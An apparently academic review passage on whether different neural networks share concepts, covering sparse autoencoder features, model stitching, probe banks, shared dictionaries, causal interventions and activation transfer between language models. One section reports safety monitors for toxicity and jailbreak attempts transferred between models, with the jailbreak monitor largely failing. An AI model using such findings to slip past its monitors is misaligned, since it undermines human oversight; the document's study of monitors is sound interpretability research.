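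The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found are also consistent with the theorem, since they may break its first condition. Any three directions in a plane have some combination that cancels out, so the theorem does not apply to three or more features that lie in the same plane. The richness condition is also doubtful for language, because a text about Paris is always about France, and many sets of features never occur together. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the second theorem for a simple kind of hierarchy, but it guarantees only that a learned feature switches on for the right inputs, not that it has the right direction.

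The tests support the theory's qualitative predictions but do not establish that atoms exist. The theorem guarantees much less than the tests found. For example, if the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. The theorem therefore does not predict a persistence rate of 70%, and that rate might also fit a looser theory in which SAEs merely rediscover common patterns.

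One prediction is more distinctive. A broad feature may vanish as a dictionary grows, because narrower features take over its work, and then return when the dictionary is larger still. For Gemini, a feature for the initial letter "a" in a dictionary of 512 features caught 88% or more of the examples for each of four two-letter beginnings. In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature caught all the examples beginning "ah" but only 24% of those beginning "ab". At 131,072, it caught at least 93% of each group again. Someone who compared two networks through dictionaries of different sizes could easily conclude that one of them lacked the concept. (The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it.)

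### From one network to two

Any criterion for shared concepts must imply that a network shares all its concepts with itself. Matching features between two dictionaries trained separately on the same network does not meet this requirement. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 42% of features matched between two such dictionaries for Pythia 160M. If the same procedure matched 42% of features between two different networks, that would therefore not be evidence that the networks differed.

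A low rate of matching between networks therefore has to be compared with a baseline from each network: the rate at which two dictionaries trained on that network match, using the same measure, threshold and dictionary size. At a correlation of 0.7, 8% of features match between Gemini and Nemotron, but this can't be read as the share of concepts the models have in common. If two Gemini dictionaries of that size matched at 90%, 8% would suggest that the models are very different. If they matched at 15%, it would suggest that the models have a good deal in common.

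A match is more informative than a failure to match, especially when the matched features reappear in many SAEs for each network. Researchers can select such features in advance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and retrained briefly. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Training one dictionary jointly on both networks avoids having to compare two separate lists of features.

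A feature that is stable within one network may not exist in others. All 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 could find a feature that only GPT-2 has, perhaps because of a peculiarity in its training data. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may be built from the same atoms, with f(x) = Az(x) in one and f′(x) = A′z(x) in the other. But their uniqueness theorem covers only a single f, so it does not show that a second network has the same z.

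Instability is just as inconclusive, because two networks could share a subspace that every SAE divides differently. For such features, comparing whole subspaces may be better, as Li and colleagues already envisaged. This criterion is coarser, because two networks would count as alike if both had a plane for the months, even if one used it to tell winter from summer and the other to put the months in order.

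## Translating activations from one network into another

Even if two networks' features do not match one to one, a map may still translate one network's whole activations into the other's. Another possible criterion is therefore that two networks share a concept if a simple map carries one network's representation of it into the other's. A complex map could compute the concept itself, so most researchers allow only affine maps.

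### Stitching two networks together

The best-known test of this kind is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. A researcher connects the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with a map, and trains only the map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the network that supplies the lower layers the source and the other network the receiver.

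For an input x, let a(x) be the source's activation and b(x) the activation the receiver would have produced at the same point. Let T be the map and U the receiver's upper layers. The stitched network then computes U(T(a(x))). In image networks, T is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position in the image. Researchers call the two layers compatible if the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver was on its own.

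There are two main ways to train the map:

- *Task-loss matching* adjusts T until U(T(a(x))) gives the right answers. These can be the correct labels or the receiver's own answers.
- *Direct matching* ignores the answers and minimises the average distance ‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖.

Direct matching and task-loss matching can disagree. Suppose the receiver represents a photograph by two numbers. The first is 0.1 for a bird and −0.1 for a lorry, the second is 5 by day and −5 by night, and the upper layers use only the first. If the source encodes only whether there is a bird, it can supply the first number exactly but not the second. Task-loss matching then gives perfect answers, while direct matching leaves an error of 5. If the source encodes only whether it is day or night, direct matching leaves an error of just 0.1, but the stitched network can't distinguish birds from lorries.

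In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) say that task-loss matching may be too lenient and direct matching may be too strict. They add a compromise that compares the stitched network with the receiver at every layer from the join to the last hidden layer.

Many researchers have taken successful stitching to mean that two networks capture similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks of the same design would fail to stitch if their internal representations were very different. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason for doubt when it found that a late layer of one network could often be stitched into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. If stitching worked only between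 similar representations, this should fail, because the late layer holds a nearly finished answer and the earlier layer holds a partly processed image.

### Colour patches, noise and birdsong

Smith and colleagues tested stitching on networks they knew used different information. They began with pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so a network could classify them by shape or by colour. One network had learned to use only shape, and another only colour. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, whichever layer they joined.

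Information about shape might still have leaked through the colour network. To rule this out, the researchers trained a source on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits. They also trained and tested the map on colour patches, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, although none of these patches contained a digit. The researchers then replaced the source network with random vectors grouped into clusters, one per class.

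| Source | Receiver | Best accuracy when stitched | Receiver on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Clusters of random noise | ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet photographs (ten classes) | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs with misleading texture | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Photographs with misleading texture | ImageNet photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

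In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used the same network as both source and receiver. They trained the map with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. Stitching succeeded again, especially at the later layers. If successful stitching were enough for sharing a concept, this network's concept of a 7 would be the same as its concept of an 8.

Smith and colleagues think that stitching works in these cases largely because the source's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters stand for. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. Clusters are enough because an affine map can send any ten points to any other ten, provided the first ten don't all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. If a layer with hundreds of neurons has ten tight clusters, the map can therefore send red to 1 or to 7, depending on the labels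 used in training. The receiver's upper layers already give the right answer for anything near the centre of one of their own clusters, so the map only has to send each source cluster near the right centre.

Defenders of stitching could object to the more extreme cases because the receiver was never meant to classify patches of colour. That objection does not apply to the first experiment, where both networks can classify the coloured digits correctly. Direct matching would rule out the extreme cases, because the map would have to reproduce the receiver's own response to a colour patch, and that response does not encode a digit.

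The last two rows of the table show that a network trained on ordinary photographs can be stitched into one trained on photographs with misleading texture, but not the other way round. This is another problem, because sharing a concept has to be a symmetric relation. A criterion based on stitching would at least have to require success in both directions. Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it may mean that no suitable map exists or only that training did not find one.

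The map can also improve the activations it receives. When Smith and colleagues stitched the shape network to itself, its accuracy rose, although a map that only passed the activations along would have left it unchanged. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a network with random weights and using the resulting accuracy as a baseline that a trained source must exceed. The same paper shows that similar geometry, assessed with a measure related to CKA, limits the error that stitching can introduce. However, the experiments with noise show that good stitching does not reliably indicate similar representations.

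### A backward test

Athanasiadis and colleagues reply that stitching needs a second requirement. Ordinary stitching checks only the forward direction, from the source's activation to the answer. They also check the backward direction, from the activation to the inputs that produce it. If two pictures produce the same activation in the source, the receiver should treat them alike too.

Their procedure has three steps:

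1. For each training picture x, start with an image of random noise and change it gradually until the source's activation for it is almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the map on the new images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary pictures, and measure how closely its answers agree with the receiver's.

Suppose a source recognises birds by the sky behind them. The image x′ that produces the same source activation as a sparrow may then be a blue blur, which the receiver classifies as "not a bird". Training on such images teaches the map to translate the source's sky activation into "not a bird", so the stitched network misclassifies a real sparrow. If the source uses the bird's shape instead, x′ has to preserve enough of that shape to produce the same activation, and the receiver is more likely to recognise it.

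To test the idea, the researchers added a few coloured pixels to small photographs so that the colour indicated the class. A network trained on these pictures relied on the pixels and did little better than chance without them. Ordinary stitching from this network into a normally trained one gave high agreement at the deep layers, even with direct matching. With the backward test, agreement soon fell to chance. The backward test also ranked other sources sensibly, with the receiver itself first, then a copy trained from different random weights, then a network trained with a different method.

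If the map learns from the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, the backward test can't work, because x′ inherits the label of x regardless of how the receiver responds to it. This case is a useful control. Its scores were about as high as in ordinary stitching, so the new images were good substitutes for the originals in the source network, and the low scores came from the receiver responding to them differently.

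The backward test is a clear improvement, but it can instead understate how well two networks agree. The new images start as noise and need not resemble any photograph, so two networks that agree about every real bird may fail the test because they react differently to strange images. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that pairs of networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs agreed more closely than other pairs, which suggests that ordinary networks have many such quirks. Whether the quirks matter depends on which inputs we want to compare the networks on. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers and had no independent standard of similarity to check the scores against.

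### Comparing only what a set of probes can read

In stitching, a map must carry over everything the receiving network needs. Lee and Kondor require less, comparing only the parts of the activations that a set of linear probes on each network can detect. They call this set a probe bank.

Suppose that two networks see the same pictures, and that each has one probe for birds and one for size:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Bird score | Size score |
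|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Ostrich | (1, 2, 1) | (3, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Lorry | (0, 4, 3) | (4, −4) | 0 | 4 |

In network 1, the bird probe reads the first neuron and the size probe reads the second. Neither probe reads the third neuron, which tracks the picture's brightness. In network 2, the bird score is half the sum of the two neurons' activations, and the size score is half their difference. Nothing in network 2 tracks brightness, so no map could fully recover network 1's activation from network 2's.

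The solution is to treat two activations of network 1 as the same if every probe gives them the same score. For example, (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 9) count as one. Merging activations this way turns the activation space into the *probe-visible quotient*. Here the quotient has two dimensions and translates exactly into network 2. The first neuron's activation is the bird score plus the size score, and the second's is the bird score minus the size score.

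Lee and Kondor prove that this always works under two conditions. First, the two networks must realise the same family of concepts, where a concept is a function that gives each input a score, and the family contains every such function that a weighted combination of the probes can produce. Second, any weighted combination of the probes that is zero for every input must be zero on the whole activation space. The proof replaces each activation with the list of scores that the probes assign to it, so two activations share a list exactly when no probe distinguishes them. Because both networks realise the same concepts, their lists belong to one common space.

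The trick with shifted labels doesn't work here, because there is only one way to translate the visible parts once we know which probe in one network gives the same scores as each probe in the other. But the theorem *assumes* that the networks realise the same concepts, so it can't serve as a criterion for whether they do.

The theorem's notion of sameness is also what philosophers call extensional, meaning that two concepts are the same if they apply to the same things to the same degree. Every living bird has feathers and no other living animal does, so a perfect probe for birds and a perfect probe for feathers would give the same score to every picture of an animal. Under the theorem, they would count as one concept. Like a comparison of distances, the theorem does not take into account what a network does with the information, so it covers only part of fat syntax.

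### Selective transfer and monitors that travel

In practice, two networks never give exactly the same scores. Lee and Kondor prove that the translation error is at most the mismatch between the concepts divided by a number that measures how distinct the probes are. Adding a near-copy of an existing probe raises this bound, because it lowers that number and covers almost nothing new.

They first tested the method on artificial data. Eight hidden numbers determined part of the activations in two spaces, of 64 and 128 dimensions, and they mixed in up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. Five probes on the first space formed the bank. They then tried to transfer concepts outside the bank, using either a map between the full activations or a map restricted to the quotient.

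| Concept to transfer | Full map | Quotient map |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of concepts in the bank | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A concept outside the bank | 0.99 | 0.52 (chance is 0.5) |

Lee and Kondor call the second row selectivity and count it in the quotient's favour. A user of the quotient map can tell that the bank does not cover the new concept, whereas a user of the full map cannot, because the concept transfers anyway. However, the full map could transfer the excluded concept so accurately because it was present in both spaces. The full map's result was therefore correct as a test of whether two networks share a concept, and the quotient map's failure showed only a gap in the bank.

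The researchers also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a language model from a different company. They trained eleven probes on Qwen, aligned the two quotients using unlabelled texts, and applied the probes to Mistral. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. As a control, the last column shows results for a network with random weights.

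| Monitor | Qwen | Mistral | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The result for sentiment is persuasive because the same procedure fails on the control, an untrained network. The map alone therefore can't explain the result, and Mistral must have learned something that corresponds to Qwen's sentiment direction. The case for harmful content is weaker, since the monitor was already mediocre and the untrained network recovers part of its performance. The monitor for jailbreaking, which looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, lost most of its usefulness. Mistral may represent such attempts differently, or the map may have missed the relevant direction.

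The quotient map was less selective on real data than on artificial data. A monitor for privacy violations, which the bank did not cover, still reached 0.68 on Mistral with the quotient map, compared with 0.93 with the full map. Privacy violations probably tend to occur with harms that the bank does cover.

### One dictionary for several networks

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. SAEs don't have this limitation, but separately trained SAEs learn different dictionaries of features, so several research groups have trained a single dictionary on two or more networks at once. This closely resembles Stich's procedure for typing mental states. The shared features correspond to his formulas, and each network's encoder maps that network's states to those features.

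The *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the simplest design. Each network's encoder contributes to one common list of feature activations z, and each network's decoder reconstructs its own activation from that list:

z = σ(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + b), x̂₁ = D₁z + c₁, x̂₂ = D₂z + c₂.

Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with a later version of itself. A feature whose decoder direction is long in one network and close to zero in the other belongs mainly to the first. But because the two networks share a single z by design, a crosscoder can't test whether a feature is active in both of them for a given text.

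Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, allow each network to disagree. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on four small language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Because the models divide text into different tokens, the researchers first found the points at which all four had read exactly the same text. Training then worked as follows:

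1. Each model's encoder gives every feature an amount.
2. In half of the training steps, on average, the models vote together on which 128 features are active. Their votes are scaled so that none dominates. In the other half, one model chosen at random decides for all four.
3. Each model's decoder reconstructs its own activation from the chosen features, and also from the amounts that each of the other models assigned to them.

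After training, features can be selected from each model's activations alone. The resulting reconstructions captured 96.6% as much variation as those from SAEs trained separately for each model. For the same piece of text, the four models had 59 of 128 features in common on average, compared with about 3 when the researchers shuffled features of similar frequency. A feature's strengths in different models had a median correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.43 when each feature was paired with its best match in a separately trained dictionary for another model.

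Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate activations before looking for features. Each model has one linear adapter into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and another back out, and all the models share small nonlinear modules. Training rewards recovering a model's own activation, recovering other models' activations for the same text, and placing activations for the same text close together. After training on four models, the researchers froze the common space and could then attach a new model by training only its two adapters.

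A single SAE trained in this space activated 32 features per text for each model. For any two models, about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap, measured as the number of features active for both models divided by the number active for either, was between 0.59 and 0.61, whereas random selection would give about 0.001. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo 2, which was added after the common space was frozen and was not used to train the SAE.

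These figures apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and a Llama model and checked whether the translated activation for a text was closest to the right one among 4,096. Four of the nine candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the other five less than 5%. One of the five was a Gemma 3 model, from the same family as a model that Ognev and colleagues included successfully. Another was a Mistral-7B model, although Lee and Kondor had transferred a sentiment monitor to a Mistral-7B model almost perfectly. The layers and methods differed, but this contrast suggests that two networks can share particular concepts even when no simple map matches their whole activations.

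Kim and colleagues also performed a kind of stitching. They translated one model's activation for the last token of a text, inserted it halfway up another model and let the second model predict the next token. The prediction matched the second model's usual one in 72% to 88% of cases, well above the rate at which the two models ordinarily agreed. It was hardly any closer to the first model's usual prediction than it was without the inserted activation. When asked to name itself, a Llama model stitched into Qwen answered that it was Qwen. We would expect these results if the translated activation conveyed what the text was about and the second model determined how that information was used. But the second model had also processed the rest of the text, so its prediction may not have depended much on the translated activation. Inserting an activation translated from a different text would show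 how much it did.

### Found in the networks or imposed by training

In both designs, the researchers reward the networks for using the same features and then measure how often they do, so high overlap is partly a product of the training objective.

A comparison with a single network shows how large this effect can be. Ognev and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs on the same Qwen model from different random weights and paired each feature with its best match. The median correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.785 for SharedSAE's dictionary across four different models. Qwen can't be less similar to itself than to Llama, so these correlations don't measure how alike the networks are. Joint training raises them by forcing all the models to divide their activations in the same way.

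However, the objective can't create agreement between networks whose activations have nothing in common. Each encoder is only a linear map followed by a simple selection, and the researchers measured the overlap on texts that they had not used in training. If Llama's activations carried no information about a feature that is active in Qwen, no linear map could predict when that feature should be active on a new text. Training imposes the choice of features and their numbering, but the same choice and numbering can work for several networks on new texts only because of what the networks' activations contain.

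Whether agreement between two networks' features is interesting depends on what the features are. The current token alone determines many of them, such as SharedSAE's separate features for the words "free" and "United". Any language model has to process the current token, and even one with random weights probably keeps much information about it. Agreement on such features would show only that both networks had received the same word, which we already knew.

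The shuffled comparison in SharedSAE doesn't address this, because it shows only how much overlap would occur by chance between unrelated features. The experiment in which Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing other models' activations doesn't address it either. In an earlier version of the system, removing the reward lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, but the models were still choosing their features together during training. Models attached later are a better test of whether the dictionary suits networks that had no part in shaping it, and they matched the original four on most measures. But the researchers trained the later models' encoders to follow the original models' choices, so their agreement was also a product of training.

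The most informative control would be to attach a network with random weights to the finished dictionary, as Lee and Kondor did with their monitors. If the random network agreed with the others on a feature as well as a trained network did, that feature would reflect the text and the method. Any additional agreement among trained networks would have to come from something they had learned.

A second control would check whether a shared dictionary can detect a concept that is *not* shared. The bird classifiers with the pink square, described earlier, would be suitable, because only one of them had learned to use the square. Shared dictionaries may be poor at this. A feature that only one model has takes up one of the 128 places and does nothing to help reconstruct the other models, so training discourages it. When Ognev and colleagues looked for features to which only one model responded,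 they found 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. Four models from different companies may really have almost no concepts of their own, but a method that penalises private features would give the same result. (In a test on artificial data, the dictionary recovered 512 planted concepts that the networks shared, and recovery collapsed when they shared none. This is reassuring about the two extremes but says little about a few private concepts among many shared ones.)

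Evidence is more convincing when the training did not directly reward it. Ognev and colleagues selected 90 features and described each one separately for each model, based on the texts that activated it most. For 88 of them, all four descriptions named the same concept. They chose the features partly for their high correlations, so the rate would probably be lower for the whole dictionary.

Ognev and colleagues also amplified features in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For the same feature in two models, the median overlap between the lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, since a geology feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. It is still far weaker than the agreement about when the features are active, and they conclude that each model still computes with the shared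 features partly in its own way.

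## Sameness of causal role under intervention

A feature can be active on the same inputs in two networks and still have different effects in each. A criterion based on causal role treats a state in one network and a state in another as the same concept if exchanging them changes each network's behaviour in the predicted way. Stitching replaces the whole activation and checks whether the answers are right, whereas an intervention test usually replaces only part of it and checks for a predicted answer, which is often wrong for the network's actual input.

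### Predicting the effect of a swap

To predict the effect of swapping a state, a researcher needs a hypothesis about what that state does. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the inner workings of a more complicated system, such as a neural network.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on sequences of tokens. Each sequence begins with between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (D), followed by a trigger (T). The network must then produce the same number of response tokens (R) and an end token (E). At least two programs can do this:

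- The *Up-Down* program has one variable, Count, which goes up by 1 for each D and down by 1 for each R. It stops when Count reaches 0.
- The *Up-Up* program counts the Ds and the Rs separately, in variables called Demo Count and Resp Count. It stops when the two are equal.

Both programs also have a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. They give the same output for every sequence, so behaviour alone can't show which of them, if either, a network has learned. An interchange intervention can:

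1. Run the network on a target sequence, such as D D D T R, and pause. Two more Rs are due.
2. Run it on a source sequence, such as D D D D D, and record the activation.
3. Replace the part of the target activation that supposedly holds the variable with the same part of the source activation.
4. Let the network continue, and compare its output with what the program would do after the same change.

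If the network has a Count variable, the swap changes it from 2 to 5, and the network should produce five more Rs. If it has Demo Count and Resp Count variables instead, the swap changes Demo Count from 3 to 5 and leaves Resp Count at 1, so the network should produce four more.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. Grant and colleagues count a swap as successful only if every remaining R and the final E are correct.

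The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter. In the version that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, an algorithm H is an abstraction of a network L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some variables I to values i,

τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x).

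Here τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The equation covers all of the algorithm's variables, whereas researchers normally calculate IIA by comparing only the outputs.

### Finding the subspace

The third step assumes that we know where the network represents the variable. It may not be in any single neuron, as a small example from Geiger and colleagues shows. A linear network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "yes" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

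Suppose the target input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Their hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). In an algorithm that stores each input in its own variable, swapping in the source's value for the first variable changes the answer to "yes". Swapping the first *neuron* in the network gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still "no". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). This adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "yes", as the algorithm does.

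Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. Let h_target and h_source be the two activations, Q a rotation matrix, I the identity matrix, and D a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate that holds the variable and a 0 for each of the others. The new activation is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source].

The formula rotates both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back. To find Q, the researcher performs thousands of swaps and adjusts Q by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

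Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the two results reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in the first layer. The best match using groups of neurons without a rotation reached 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object also solves the task, but it scored about 50%, which is chance.

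Another experiment used the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into one part for each word. The subspace stored the two words, which later layers could compare, rather than a concept of entailment. The same test failed to split the matching-pair variable in the other network. Perfect IIA for a variable can therefore hide a difference in what the variable is made of, and finding that difference takes further interventions.

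### Networks that count in different ways

Grant and colleagues applied DAS to GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network that read one token at a time and carry a single state forward. The networks were more than 99% accurate. In the Multi-Object task, where the Ds came in three varieties and the Rs were a different token, the variables of the Up-Down program fitted much better than those of the Up-Up program. In one LSTM, two neurons seemed to track Count closely, but swapping just those two gave an IIA of only 0.40, so correlating with Count was not enough to give them its causal role.

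Even with the rotated Count variable, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, so it did not behave quite like a variable in a computer program. People make similar errors when they compare quantities. Small numbers also appear more often in training, because the count in every sequence of twelve Ds passes through one, two and three.

Small transformers reached the same accuracy in another way. At every step, they recalculate the number of remaining Rs from all the earlier tokens. Replacing the state at the latest position therefore doesn't change the count the way it would in a GRU, which stores a running total there.

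### Model Alignment Search

DAS compares a network with an algorithm. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends it to compare two networks with each other. Each network gets its own rotation into a common space, where the researcher exchanges the chosen coordinates. If the source is network j and the target is network i,

h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ) Qᵢ h_target + Dⱼ Qⱼ h_source].

This is the DAS formula with a different network supplying the source activation. Each Q can also multiply the whole activation by a constant, because the two networks' activations may differ in scale.

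Model Alignment Search (MAS) trains the two rotations on swaps in four directions: from the first network to the second, from the second to the first, and from each network to itself. The swaps within a network encourage each rotation to separate what affects behaviour from what doesn't. The score is the IIA of the worst direction, so a high score requires success in every direction, and the relation is symmetric. Each network needs one map, so comparing n networks takes n maps, whereas ordinary stitching takes n(n − 1).

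A swap can transfer everything that matters to behaviour, in which case the target network should continue as the source network would have done. It can also transfer a single variable, such as Count. That makes it possible to compare networks trained on different tasks:

| Task | What the network must do |
|---|---|
| Multi-Object | produce one R for each D, with three kinds of D |
| Same-Object | do the same, but with one token serving as both D and R |
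| Modulo | produce as many Rs as the remainder after dividing the number of Ds by 4 |
| Rounding | produce as many Rs as the number of Ds rounded to the nearest multiple of 3 |
| Arithmetic | carry out up to ten additions and subtractions, writing the running total after each |

Grant trained GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers on number tasks, with two networks per task variant, until they were more than 99.99% accurate.

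### Where MAS disagrees with RSA and stitching

Two GRUs were trained on the Multi-Object task from different starting weights. Exchanging their representations preserved behaviour, both at the hidden state and at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. RSA scored the embeddings much lower than the hidden states, which could suggest that the networks represented the tokens differently. But part of the disagreement arises because Grant correlated the ranks of the distances between representations. Correlating the actual distances brought the embeddings' score back almost to its ceiling.

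RSA and CKA found considerable similarity between the hidden states of GRUs and transformers, but the MAS score was low. We would expect this if the GRU keeps a running total and the transformer recalculates it. States at the same point in a sequence can have similar geometry in both networks, even though only the GRU depends on its latest state for the number of Rs remaining. RSA and CKA compare only recorded activations, so they cannot detect this difference. But the low MAS score depends on where the researcher swaps states. A stepwise version of MAS, which swaps the states at every position up to a chosen point, can transfer information to a network that keeps drawing on earlier states.

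Stitching was more lenient than MAS. Between two Multi-Object GRUs, a stitching map of rank 2, which passes on only two numbers, worked almost perfectly, whereas DAS and MAS could compress the behaviour to about four dimensions. Grant gives two reasons. A stitching map can use information that the source network contains but doesn't use. It also replaces the whole target activation, so it needs to produce only one suitable activation for each behaviour, whereas MAS has to insert its coordinates into many different target activations and leave the rest of each one unchanged. Grant acknowledges that MAS still does not guarantee that a swap transfers only information the source uses.

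In a less artificial test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on either toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones, but for non-toxic models it worked about equally well with both kinds.

### One number, several codes

DAS found a single number variable in the GRUs trained on the Multi-Object, Modulo and Rounding tasks. Swapping this variable between two networks worked less well than swapping it within one. The two swaps should work about equally well if all the networks encoded numbers in the same way, so Grant concludes that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

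The Modulo networks have another possible explanation. Three Ds and seven Ds require the same response in that task, so a network does not need to distinguish them. If it keeps only the remainder, its state lacks the information a Multi-Object network would need to distinguish three from seven. The networks would then differ in how much information they hold about the number, as well as in how they encode it. This explanation works less well for Rounding. Although 3 and 4 both round to 3, one more D takes them to 4 and 5, which round to different numbers, so a Rounding network needs the exact count until the trigger appears.

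A GRU trained on the Arithmetic task has to track both the number of operations remaining, which falls by one at a time, and the running total, which can jump from 7 to 18. MAS aligned the Multi-Object network's Count well with the number of remaining operations but less well with the running total. The remaining operations never exceed 10, while the total can reach 20, so Grant repeated the comparison using only totals from 1 to 10. The score for the running total rose considerably but was still lower than the score for the remaining operations. The Arithmetic GRU seems to have one code for counting down and another for adding, and only the first is close to the code of a network that learned to count.

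Whether the two codes count as two *concepts* of number depends on which maps between them are permitted. MAS allowed only rotations and a uniform change of scale. If one network's number code were the same as the other's except for a stretch along a single direction, these maps could not undo the stretch and the score might fall, even though the two states had the same causes and effects.

### Transfer between language models

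In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested transfer between four larger language models from different companies: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three process text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 used in the study processes it in both directions.

The first test, a control on geometry, compared trained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 models with versions that had random weights. The trained pair should have been more similar, but in the middle layers its CKA was only about 0.01, compared with 0.8 for the random pair. A few very large activations probably dominated the score. The share of nearest neighbours in common was higher for the trained pair, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the random pair.

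Next, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small nonlinear network to translate one model's middle-layer activation for a question into another's. A translation counted as correct if, of the target model's activations for 20 new questions, it was closest to the one for the same question. An untrained translator served as a control.

The last test was causal. The target model received only the prompt "Answer:", and the translated activation replaced its own at the last position of a middle layer. The model then wrote 25 tokens. The transfer counted as successful if the model's representation of this text was closest to its representation of the source question. As a control, the target also received the translated activation for a wrong question. Each pair of models was tested on ten questions with three random seeds each, for a total of 30 trials. Chance was 5% in both tests.

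| Source and target | Translation correct | Untrained translator | Transfer successful | Wrong activation inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 5% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 15% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Translation successfully predicted the target model's activations in all three pairs of left-to-right models, but the translated activation influenced the target's output in only one pair. Predicting an activation successfully therefore did not ensure that the prediction could play the same causal role.

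The one positive result is fragile. It rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The statistical test treats the trials as independent, but the three seeds for each question use the same translated activation, so the seven successes could have come from as few as three questions. The successful texts were also rarely correct answers. Given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and given the activation for a question about the wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have.

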